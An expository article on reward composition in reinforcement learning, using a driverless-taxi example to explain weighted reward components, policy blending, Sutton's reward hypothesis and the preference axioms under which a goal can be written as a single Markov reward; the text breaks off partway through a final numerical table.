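# Reward composition in reinforcement learning: weighted components and the reward hypothesis

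## Rewards, components and weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total of some number, called the reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, steer stratospheric balloons and turn language models into usable assistants. Most such tasks have several aims at once (a robot should move fast, but also save its battery and not break things), but the learning algorithm works with one number per step. The usual solution is reward composition, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each aim and combines them by a formula, most often by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results.

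### States, actions and returns

An agent might control a driverless taxi that is carrying a passenger across town. At each step, which lasts a minute in this example, the agent receives a state consisting of the taxi's position and speed, the surrounding traffic and the battery charge. It picks an action, such as turning, speeding up or braking. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, since the agent doesn't control the other cars. A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. "Always take the ring road" is a policy, and so is a large neural network that turns camera images into steering.

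Along with the new state comes a reward, $R(s,a)$, which depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$. Suppose for now that it is −1 for every minute on the road. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole ride, so a ride of 30 minutes has a return of −30 and a ride of 24 minutes a return of −24, and an agent that maximizes return will learn to hurry. Because traffic is partly random, the agent can only maximize an average, the expected return of its policy $\pi$:

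$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by it. With $\gamma = 1$ every minute counts equally, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ later minutes count slightly less, and the two rides have returns of about −26.0 and −21.4. A ride's sum is finite because the ride ends. For a taxi that drove forever at −1 a minute, the undiscounted sum would be infinite, but the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.99$ would be −100. Roy's (2024) doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that the agent in effect looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

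A value function gives the expected return from a given state onward under a given policy. At the fork, the slow route is worth −30 and the fast one −24 (undiscounted), so the fork's value is −27 under a policy that chooses between them by tossing a coin. Halfway along the slow route, the value is −15. The reward is −1 on every road, so only the values distinguish a good turning from a poor one. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state after it. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and many learning algorithms adjust their value estimates until they satisfy it.

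Mathematicians call this whole arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the taxi got there. A reward is also called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action.

### Several costs, one number

A taxi's travel time matters, but so do electricity, which the operator pays for, and hard braking, which passengers dislike. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes, uses 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and involves 2 hard brakes, while route B takes 24 minutes, uses 8 kWh and involves 4. Route B is faster, but route A is cheaper to run and smoother. Neither is better on all three measures, so an algorithm that must rank policies has no ranking to use while the measures are kept separate.

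Roy uses the term reward composition for "assembling a reward function from multiple distinct components", and notes that most reward functions have such parts inside them even though a single number comes out. One of his examples is a self-driving car that has to reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid obstacles; another is a grasping robot that has to move objects without wasting energy or damaging its surroundings. In the simplest and commonest case the composite reward is a weighted sum of $k$ components:

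$$R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots + w_kR_k$$

Each $R_i$ is a reward component and each $w_i$ is its weight. Because the sum can be regrouped, the expected return of the composite reward is the same weighted sum of the components' expected returns, $J_R = w_1J_1 + \dots + w_kJ_k$, provided that all components share one discount factor. A designer can therefore score a whole ride from its component totals instead of minute by minute.

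For the taxi, the components are the negatives of the minutes, the kWh and the number of hard brakes. Suppose the weights are 1 per minute, 0.5 per kWh and 4 per hard brake, so that one hard brake counts as much as 4 minutes or 8 kWh. Route A then scores $-(30 + 3 + 8) = -41$ and route B scores $-(24 + 4 + 16) = -44$, so A is better. If the weight on time doubles, A scores $-71$ and B scores $-68$, so B is better.

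| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 30 | 24 |
| Energy (kWh) | 6 | 8 |
| Hard brakes | 2 | 4 |
| Score at weights 1, 0.5 and 4 | −41 | −44 |
| Score at weights 2, 0.5 and 4 | −71 | −68 |

The choice changes to B, although the roads and the car are the same. The change happens at a time penalty of 1.5 per minute, where both routes score −56. If the correct penalty is well below 1.5, a designer can misjudge it considerably and still get the right route, but close to 1.5 a small error can produce the wrong one.

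Discounting can flip the choice too, which is easy to forget because the discount factor looks like a technical setting. Spread the time and energy evenly over each ride, put A's two hard brakes in the first minute and B's four in the last, and apply a discount factor of 0.98 per minute. At the original weights A now scores −33.0 and B −32.5. B's brakes come late enough to count for much less. (The scores in the table are undiscounted.)

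Rescoring the two taxi rides with double the weight on time required only the log, with no new driving. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) builds a training method on this fact. The paper writes a composite reward in the general form $f(\psi, c_1, \dots, c_k)$, where the $c_i$ are measured components and $\psi$ specifies how to combine them. The method stores the components, so the same experience can yield a reward under many different specifications. However, rescoring can only rerank the rides in the log, so it cannot find a third route that the new weights would favor but the taxi never drove.

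### Sums, gates and minimums

Weighted sums are used in very different fields. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, starts from a correctness score with weight 1, adds a weighted reward for grounding, and subtracts weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. Each term counts whether or not the answer is correct. The components were hard to measure because the training software passed the reward function only the model's text and the reference answer, so the code had to parse the transcript to recover grounding, cost and redundancy. The taxi's components are easier to measure because it has a clock and an electricity meter on board.

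*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum of three quality scores as the reward only when the language model's output is valid. The weights add up to 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 1. If the output is invalid, the reward is a fixed number, either 0 or −1 depending on the configuration.

Other composites barely resemble a sum. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), each component turns an error in controlling the fusion plasma, such as the distance of the plasma current from its target, into a score between 0 and 1. The scores are then combined with a smooth minimum, in which the worst score dominates. The stated reason is that a plain weighted sum lets the policy trade one objective for another, and the designers wanted all of them met to a comparable degree. For example, scores of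 0.9 and 0.3 have a plain average of 0.6, while a smooth minimum of the usual exponential kind, at an illustrative sharpness of −5, gives about 0.33. Raising the better score to 1.0 lifts the average to 0.65 but slightly lowers the smooth minimum, to about 0.32. The design still adds one term to the minimum, a 0 or 1 for the phase of operation.

### Combining policies and dividing tasks

Reward composition combines the components into one reward before or during training, and one policy learns from that reward. An alternative is to train a separate policy on each component and combine the finished policies. For the taxi, this would mean training one driver only for speed, one only for economy and one only for smoothness, then blending their choices by some rule.

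In one idealized case the two procedures give the same result. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, consider training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference policy, as is common for language models. The best policy for a reward $R$ then picks each option with a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Because the reward is in the exponent, adding weighted rewards corresponds to taking the ratio of each policy's probability to the reference probability, raising it to the power of that reward's weight, and multiplying the results.

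At the taxi's fork, suppose the reference policy chooses each route half the time and $\beta = 3$. Route A leads by 3 points on the original composite reward, so the best policy chooses it at odds of $e^{3/3}$, about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. The specialist for speed chooses A only 12% of the time, while the specialists for energy and braking each choose it 66% of the time. Converting the specialists' percentages to odds, raising them to the powers 1, 0.5 and 4 (the original weights) and multiplying the results also gives about 2.7 to 1.

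The match is exact only if every specialist is optimal for its own reward and all share the same reference and penalty. For language models, blending is a further approximation because in practice it happens one token at a time rather than over whole answers. Even so, Hamidieh and colleagues found that when the target reward combined rewards they had already trained on, blending recovered most of the reward gain that fresh training would have brought.

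Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that blending policies is better than summing weighted rewards. They object that weights are an unreliable control because rewards differ in scale and calibration, and that conflicting aims compete within each update of the model. Their method trains one policy per reward, plus a shared negative policy that captures failure on any of them, all inside one language model. On tests of scientific question answering, it beat the strongest alternative by 17.8 points with one small model and by 0.6 with another, so the advantage seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

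Splitting a task into subtasks is different from splitting a reward into components. Subtasks follow one another, while components apply at the same time. A taxi drives to the pick-up point, then drives to the destination, then parks, but in any given minute it uses both time and electricity and may also brake hard. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys hierarchical reinforcement learning, which gives each subtask its own sub-policy. A robot might have one for "reach the stairs" and another for "descend to the first floor". A good division speeds up learning, and skills learned for one task can be reused in another, but a poor division slows learning or rules out the best behavior. The choice of subtasks is independent of how the reward is built, so a taxi with three sub-policies still needs a way to weigh minutes against hard brakes in each of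 them.

### Three questions behind the taxi's choice

When the taxi takes a route its passengers dislike, there are three possible causes. Perhaps no single number can express what the passengers and operator want. Perhaps a single number can, but not one calculated from minutes, kWh and hard brakes with these weights. Or the reward may be right, but training may have failed to produce the behavior it favors.

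Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing expected cumulative reward. It requires only that a suitable scalar reward exist, so a poor set of weights is no evidence against it. For example, if a passenger's train leaves in 25 minutes, a 26-minute ride to the station is as useless as a 29-minute one. A fixed penalty per minute can't reflect this, but a single reward can if it includes one large penalty for any arrival after the deadline.

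Comparing two routes does little to show whether a particular formula's components and weights express the goal. Let $t$, $e$ and $b$ be the penalties for a minute, a kWh and a hard brake. If a passenger prefers A to B, the designer learns only that $e + b$ exceeds $3t$, which a vast range of weights satisfies. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives measurable outcomes from a task's objectives, then finds the whole set of weights that agree with the preferences people have stated. The agent may also find routes that the designer didn't consider. A taxi that drove slowly across town in 38 minutes, using 5 kWh and never braking hard, would score −40.5, which is higher than either A or B. Some passengers would be happy with that ride, but a designer who had checked only A and B wouldn't have asked about it.

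Training can still go wrong when the reward formula is right. Roy says a reward function should let the agent learn efficiently and lead to behavior that matches the designer's intentions, but that these two demands often conflict. A reward given only on arrival clearly defines the taxi's goal, but an untrained agent driving at random may take a very long time to arrive anywhere. Until it does, every policy it tries gets the same reward of zero.

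## What the reward hypothesis says

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). A scalar is a single number. The taxi's operator wants short rides, low electricity bills and calm passengers, and if Sutton is right, one number per minute can express all of that.

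### From a web page to a textbook

Sutton usually gets the credit for the hypothesis, but the 2018 edition of his standard reinforcement learning textbook with Andrew Barto credits the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting it. Littman also recorded a lecture on it for an online course, and *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, cites both Sutton and Littman for the wording. In the textbook's examples, a robot in a maze can get −1 for every step until it escapes, and a robot that collects empty cans can get +1 for each one. Sutton and Barto write that reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

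Sutton has defended using a single number for reward ever since, though not as a certainty. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview by the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said it had taken him many years to become comfortable with the idea. He regards the several goals people feel they have, such as money, a nice house and good relationships, as parts of getting reward. He thinks people are good at making the trade-offs the world forces on them, even when the goals seem incomparable. He allowed that reward might "maybe" need several dimensions to account for curiosity, which people seem to value apart from food or comfort, but he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" until the evidence goes against it. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defended the need for goals by arguing that without one "there's no right thing to say", which leaves open whether a single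 number can express them.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) compares the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that a simple formal machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Computer scientists build on that thesis without having proved it, and reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat Sutton's hypothesis the same way. Abel and colleagues want researchers to notice what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, without abandoning the hypothesis.

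### The sentence taken apart

Sutton's hypothesis covers *all* goals, so a single goal with no matching reward would refute it. Whether such a goal exists depends partly on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences among histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, allow a task to be a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies. For example, two taxi policies might differ only in what they would do on a bridge that neither ever crosses, and a designer might prefer the one that would slow down there. No reward can favor that policy, because both collect the same rewards. The designer's preference is a counterexample if goals are rankings of policies, but it doesn't count as a goal if goals are preferences among histories, because the two policies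 produce identical histories.

*Well thought of* is the vaguest phrase in the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues take it to mean that the reward must rank every pair of policies as the goal ranks them. A weaker reading would require only that the reward rank the right policy best. A reward of 1 for taking route A and 0 for everything else would then be adequate for a passenger who likes A best, although it ranks route B no higher than a crash. A practical reading takes "well" to mean "usefully", and no theorem could settle whether the hypothesis is true in that sense.

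*Maximization* describes what the agent tries to do. The agent doesn't have to reach the maximum, as Sutton and Barto stress in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote. The goal can also be to keep something steady. If the taxi's cabin should stay at 21 degrees, the reward can be minus the number of degrees the temperature is above or below 21.

The next phrase, *expected value*, means that the agent compares choices by their average total reward. Suppose a quiet road always takes 24 minutes, while the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes one time in ten. Both average 24 minutes, so they tie at a reward of −1 per minute. An agent that judged by the worst case would take the quiet road. The hypothesis still allows some caution, because the designer can change the reward instead of the averaging. With an extra penalty of 2 for each minute after the 30th, the quiet road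 averages −24 and the motorway −30.

*Cumulative sum* means that the rewards from each moment are added together. If one ride has a single brake of strength 5 and another has two brakes of strength 3, the first has the better total (−5 against −6), but a passenger who remembers only the worst moment prefers the second (−3 against −5). Sutton's sentence doesn't mention discounting. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary between 0 and 1 from step to step, so their definition covers plain totals, discounted totals and long-run averages. Fewer goals would qualify if they allowed only plain totals.

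Much of the difficulty comes from the word *received*. A passenger might not mind one hard brake in a ride but mind two. If the reward is Markov and the state doesn't record earlier braking, a ride with one hard brake can score the same as a ride with none only if a hard brake never carries a penalty. Two hard brakes then carry no penalty either, so the reward fails to match the preference. A reward that may depend on the whole history can match it. The reward at each step can be the change in the passenger's rating of the ride so far, for instance 0 at the first hard brake and −10 at the second, so that the rewards add up to the final rating.

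Bowling and colleagues show that this trick works for any preferences that meet the standard conditions of rational choice. They don't consider it a full answer, because computing the reward may require remembering everything that has happened. They find that preferences must meet one further condition, about how they carry over time, for the reward to depend only on the latest experience. The taxi example is easy to fix by adding a brake counter to the state, so that a Markov reward can subtract 10 for the second brake.

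The remaining term is *scalar*. As with routes A and B, separate numbers for time, energy and braking don't give a ranking until someone adds a rule for combining or ordering them. Abel and colleagues raise the possibility that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. This differs from being indifferent between, say, an apple and a banana. Scalar rewards can represent indifference with equal numbers, but they can't represent two options being incomparable. Sutton answers that people do choose in such cases. That is true, but a choice doesn't prove that the person has a stable rate of exchange between the values, and they might choose differently tomorrow for no reason.

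### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

The taxi's observations don't include whether its passenger felt sick, but the operator knows because the passenger filled in a complaint form. Two rides can therefore produce the same observations for the taxi and still differ a great deal to the operator.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals from objective goals. With a subjective goal, the preferences belong to the agent, and the agent must be able to compute the reward from its own observations. If a taxi agent gives two rides that look identical to it, but one makes the passenger sick, both rides must get the same reward. With an objective goal, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and who sends the reward from outside. The taxi's operator can then give a lower reward for the ride that made the passenger sick, though the taxi cannot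 observe the reason. Bowling and colleagues' result also holds for objective goals, with the designer's histories in place of the agent's. In this case, the designer applies the discounting before sending each reward, so the agent only has to sum the rewards.

A taxi whose own sensors don't provide enough information to compute a suitable reward may still receive one, but someone has to keep watching the taxi and sending the reward.

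Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind, explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, that external reward is unproblematic in machine learning because the researcher designs it to specify what the agent should achieve. Animals have no such designer. An animal that eats an apple gets a taste, not points, and must somehow work out what the taste is worth. Two psychologists, Juechems and Summerfield, call this the paradox of reward. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn sensations into signals of pleasure. People may also set themselves targets, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and generate reward as they get closer. Haas doesn't choose between these explanations and assumes only that minds assign rewards to what they sense.

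### Existence, design, learning and intelligence

Sutton's hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists for every goal. This is easily confused with three other claims: that a designer can find this reward, that an agent trained on it will learn the desired behavior, and that intelligence arises from maximizing reward.

Abel and Herrmann describe a fast algorithm that takes a small, fully specified environment and a task, and either returns a matching reward or reports that none exists. But the task must be specified precisely, for example as a complete list of acceptable policies, and a taxi designer who could write that list would have little need for a reward.

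The slides of *On Tasks and Rewards* list ignoring learning dynamics among their assumptions. A reward can rank the right policy first without any algorithm ever reaching it. Even an agent that learns the right behavior may not care about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, and that these need not be about reward. A taxi trained to save minutes might just come to prefer the ring road, and keep that preference after the roads change.

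In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose that every ability that belongs to intelligence can be explained as a means of collecting as much reward as possible. They explicitly distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals. Their thesis concerns the abilities that come from pursuing any one goal. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes hunger still needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and deceive other squirrels. Even an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company that collects pebbles.

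Silver and colleagues propose that a rich environment produces the abilities associated with intelligence, almost regardless of the reward. They point to AlphaZero, a program that got no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and that discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. They don't guarantee how fast agents will learn, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They call it a conjecture that powerful agents will in practice become intelligent this way.

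Hanson thought *Reward is Enough* should have covered how agents build models of the world. In their interview, Sutton said that reward is enough to specify the problem but not the solution. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) denies even that reward maximization can explain abilities such as language, knowledge and imitation. Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected that one scalar reward is not enough and that agents need several. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" is perhaps a better slogan, which would shift the emphasis away from the numerical reward.

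The pebble example seems to show that the best possible pebble collector would be very intelligent. It doesn't show whether a learning process that starts from nothing would become that intelligent. For that, the thesis relies on the conjecture.

Neither the reward hypothesis nor the thesis of Silver and colleagues implies the other. A reward for satisfying hunger might be enough to produce a clever squirrel even if some human goals can't be expressed as rewards, and every goal might be expressible as a reward even if no agent ever became good at maximizing it. Bowling and colleagues connect the two through a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and all goals can be expressed as rewards, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building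 AI, though "solving" here means learning to maximize any reward in any environment, which is a demanding requirement.

### Sutton and Haas on human motives

Sutton and Haas discussed the reward hypothesis at a Schwartz Reisman Institute conference in Toronto in 2023. Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that they agreed reward is fundamental to moral thinking and decision-making. For example, a person may pick up litter partly for the approval of others, and norms shift as societies come to approve of different things. They disagreed on exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain, and on whether to recognize AI agents as individuals.

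Taha separates reward from pain with the example of an athlete who trains through pain to reach a later goal. The example doesn't require this separation, since the pain could be a negative reward that a larger positive reward outweighs. Haas's guide instead uses the difference between reward and value. Grinding coffee beans, for example, has a high value only because it leads to coffee. Sutton and Haas also suggested that a rational agent could set goals that bring no immediate reward but serve a longer-term purpose. The reward hypothesis already covers such goals because it concerns cumulative reward.

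A harder case would be someone who works for a result they won't live to see, since they can't receive a reward after they die. A defender of the hypothesis would probably answer that the work itself is satisfying, and so rewarding now. This may be true, but the same answer could be given for anything a person might do.

### Is the hypothesis circular?

Anyone can write down a reward that fits a behavior after the fact. If a taxi drives into a canal, a reward of +1 for every meter closer to the canal would favor that behavior. Even a reward that is always zero fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal, as Abel and Herrmann point out in discussing how to infer rewards from behavior. Silver and colleagues likewise accept that a specially chosen reward can encode any behavior. Saying that an agent was maximizing reward therefore explains nothing if the reward was chosen to fit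 what the agent had already done.

The hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues read it avoids this circularity because it can be false. They start with a goal rather than behavior, and the reward has to reproduce the goal's entire ranking. A reward that is always zero ranks the canal and the airport equally, so it fails for anyone who prefers the airport. The passenger who forgives one hard brake has consistent preferences, but no Markov reward matches them if the state doesn't count hard brakes. Separating goals from behavior also lets Bowling and colleagues answer the psychologists who have shown that people choose irrationally, since a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

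However, the charge of circularity is justified when defenders are free to change the state. They can answer the brake example by adding a counter to the state, answer the next example by adding a clock, and continue until the state contains the whole history. Every preference that satisfies the conditions of rational choice can then be expressed as a reward. A cyclical preference for A over B, B over C and C over A still cannot, but few people would call that a goal.

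Some of what Sutton has said about people is also hard to test. He told Hanson that a person's many goals are strategies for getting one reward, and also that "we don't know what our rewards are". If the only evidence about someone's reward is what they choose, then no choice can count against his claim about goals. Neuroscience offers a little independent evidence. Haas describes experiments in which researchers infer from people's choices how much each option is worth to them, then compare these values with signals in the brain. In one line of this work, people valued larger payments less as the mental effort required to earn them increased, which suggests that the brain weighs money and effort on a common scale. But money and effort are easier to compare than happiness and justice.

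## When a preference can be written as a single reward

Bowling and colleagues identify the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. The conditions are five axioms, which are requirements on a person's preferences. A Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if they meet all five. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The fifth is new, and ordinary goals can violate it.

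### Preferences over lotteries

Because traffic is partly random, a taxi's policy determines only how probable each history is. Decision theorists call such a set of probabilities a lottery. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories. In their notation, $A \succsim B$ means $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \sim B$ means the two are equally good, and $pA + (1-p)B$ is the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. The motorway that takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise is written 0.9(20 minutes) + 0.1(60 minutes).

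A goal of this kind does not depend on the roads. A passenger who prefers a 20-minute ride to a 24-minute one has that preference in any town, and the town only limits which lotteries the taxi can bring about.

Bowling and colleagues compare two policies by the lotteries they produce after $n$ steps, for every $n$. One policy is at least as good as the other if, from some step onward, its lottery is always at least as good. Which policy has the better lottery may change early on, but if it keeps changing forever, neither policy counts as better and they don't count as equal. Two policies can therefore go unranked even when the person ranks every pair of lotteries.

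### Completeness and values that resist comparison

The completeness axiom requires that for any two lotteries $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both). Under this axiom, a passenger offered a fast ride and a smooth one may prefer either or be indifferent, but cannot consider them incomparable.

Some choices seem to call for that answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes someone deciding whether to spend an annual bonus on a new car or donate it to Oxfam. If this person were indifferent, taking a dollar off the car's price would make them choose the car. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the options aren't equally good, even though neither is better.

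Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes two ideas that writers often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but the reverse isn't true. For example, justice and mercy plausibly have no common unit, yet a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang for the incomparability of justice and mercy, but she uses the example to argue that values without a common unit can still be compared.

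In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that completeness forces a designer to reject both incomparable and incommensurable values. They ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Completeness alone doesn't require a common currency, since someone could rank every walk against every breakfast without one. Their conclusion still holds for rewards, because the first four axioms together produce a numerical scale that serves as a common currency.

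Philosophers still disagree about how common incomparability is. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that it never occurs among concrete things that have value, because there are more ways of comparing them than people suppose. She defends one called parity, in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good. Parity might preserve rational choice, but preferences would still violate completeness. A reward can't express parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

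The problem also affects rewards learned from human judgments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data usually have to pick one of two options, even when they find the two incomparable. These forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lets the human expert report that two options are incomparable, and uses a reward with several dimensions.

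### Transitivity and independence

Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. The usual defense is that people who violate it can be exploited. A passenger who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and would end up with the original ride and less money.

A harder challenge comes from spectrum arguments, which the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* discusses. One violent stop that sprains a passenger's neck seems better than ten stops that are very slightly gentler. Those ten seem better than a hundred that are gentler still, and so on, down to millions of tremors that a passenger barely notices over a lifetime of rides. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the sprained neck is better than the tremors, which many people find impossible to believe.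 They can reject one of the judgments in the series, but it's hard to say which. Or they can hold that two neighbors in the series are incomparable, which keeps transitivity but gives up completeness.

The independence axiom concerns mixtures. For any lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C$$

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend it in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining a coin that has landed but is still covered. Suppose that on heads the taxi breaks down whichever route the passenger chose, and on tails it drives the chosen route. The choice matters only on tails, so a passenger who prefers route A should choose A even before seeing the coin.

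Many people break this rule in gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In a common version, they first choose between a certain \$1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Then they choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of \$5 million. The only difference between the pairs is that both options in the first include an 89% chance of \$1 million, which becomes an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Under independence, changing a part that both options share can't reverse the choice. Someone who stands by both choices may reply that certainty has value in itself, which a calculation that treats each probability separately leaves out.

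Independence also doesn't specify whether it covers the agent's own random choices or only chance in the environment. Some training methods give the agent a bonus for choosing randomly, so that it prefers tossing a coin between two equally good roads to settling on either. Independence rules out this preference if it covers the agent's own coin tosses, because a mixture of two equally good options must be exactly as good as each of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, which makes the bonus compatible with the axioms.

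### Continuity and the infinitely bad outcome

Continuity requires a break-even point. If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there must be some probability $p$ for which

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B$$

Suppose the three outcomes are rides of 20, 24 and 60 minutes. A passenger who cares only about average time breaks even at $p = 0.9$. One who dreads delays might need $p = 0.97$ to give up the certain 24-minute ride. Continuity requires only that some break-even point exists, so it allows both preferences.

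If a fatal crash replaces the 60-minute ride, a preference can violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a "safety first" preference, under which any chance of the disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. The 20-minute ride is then better than the 24-minute one if it carries no risk of a crash, but worse if the risk is even one in a billion. No crash probability makes the two options equally good, as continuity would require.

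Few passengers follow such a rule, which would have them accept an extra hour on the road to cut the risk of a crash by one in a billion. A designer might still want a machine to follow it. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences meet the other three axioms but not continuity, a list of numbers can represent them, with each number counting only when all the earlier ones tie. The safety-first passenger can therefore rank every ride, although no number of minutes is equivalent to a crash. In Chang's terms, the minutes and the crash are comparable but incommensurable.

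### A reward that remembers everything

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ that assigns every history a number so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher average utility. The proof derives these numbers from break-even points. If the 20-minute ride has a utility of 1 and the 60-minute ride has a utility of 0, then the 24-minute ride has a utility of 0.9 for the passenger who breaks even at $p = 0.9$ and 0.97 for the one who breaks even at $p = 0.97$. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

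A utility scores a whole history, whereas an agent receives rewards step by step. Let $t$ be a transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and let $h \cdot t$ be the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for $t$ as the change in utility it causes:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Like the changes in the passenger's running rating, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole ride (minus the utility of the empty history), so the first four axioms already guarantee a reward of this kind. But it is hard to specify in practice. If there are ten possible transitions each minute, there are $10^{30}$ possible histories of 30 minutes, and the designer may need a separate number for each, whereas a Markov reward needs only ten numbers.

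### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is what makes the shorter list possible. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of it. The axiom requires that each transition have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

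The formula looks forbidding because it uses only preferences between lotteries, without assuming any numerical scale. In terms of utility it is much simpler:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Putting $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever the futures are. Suppose $t$ is a minute in a traffic jam and $\gamma(t) = 1$. A coin toss will give the passenger either a scenic ride or a dull one, and the jam must come before one of the two. The axiom requires the passenger not to care which ride the jam comes before, even if they much prefer the scenic one.

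The theorem is that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the empty history has utility 0 and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The proof of the main direction is short. It defines $r(t)$ as the utility of a history that consists of $t$ alone, then applies the simpler form of the axiom with $A$ as the history $h$ and $B$ as the empty history. The left side becomes $u(t \cdot h) - r(t)$ and the right side becomes $\gamma(t)u(h)$. Rearranging gives the theorem's equation.

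For a small numerical case, let $j$ be a minute in a jam and $b$ a minute with a hard brake. Suppose a passenger's break-even points give these utilities:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| $j$ | −2 |
| $b$ | −10 |
| $j$, then $b$ | −11 |

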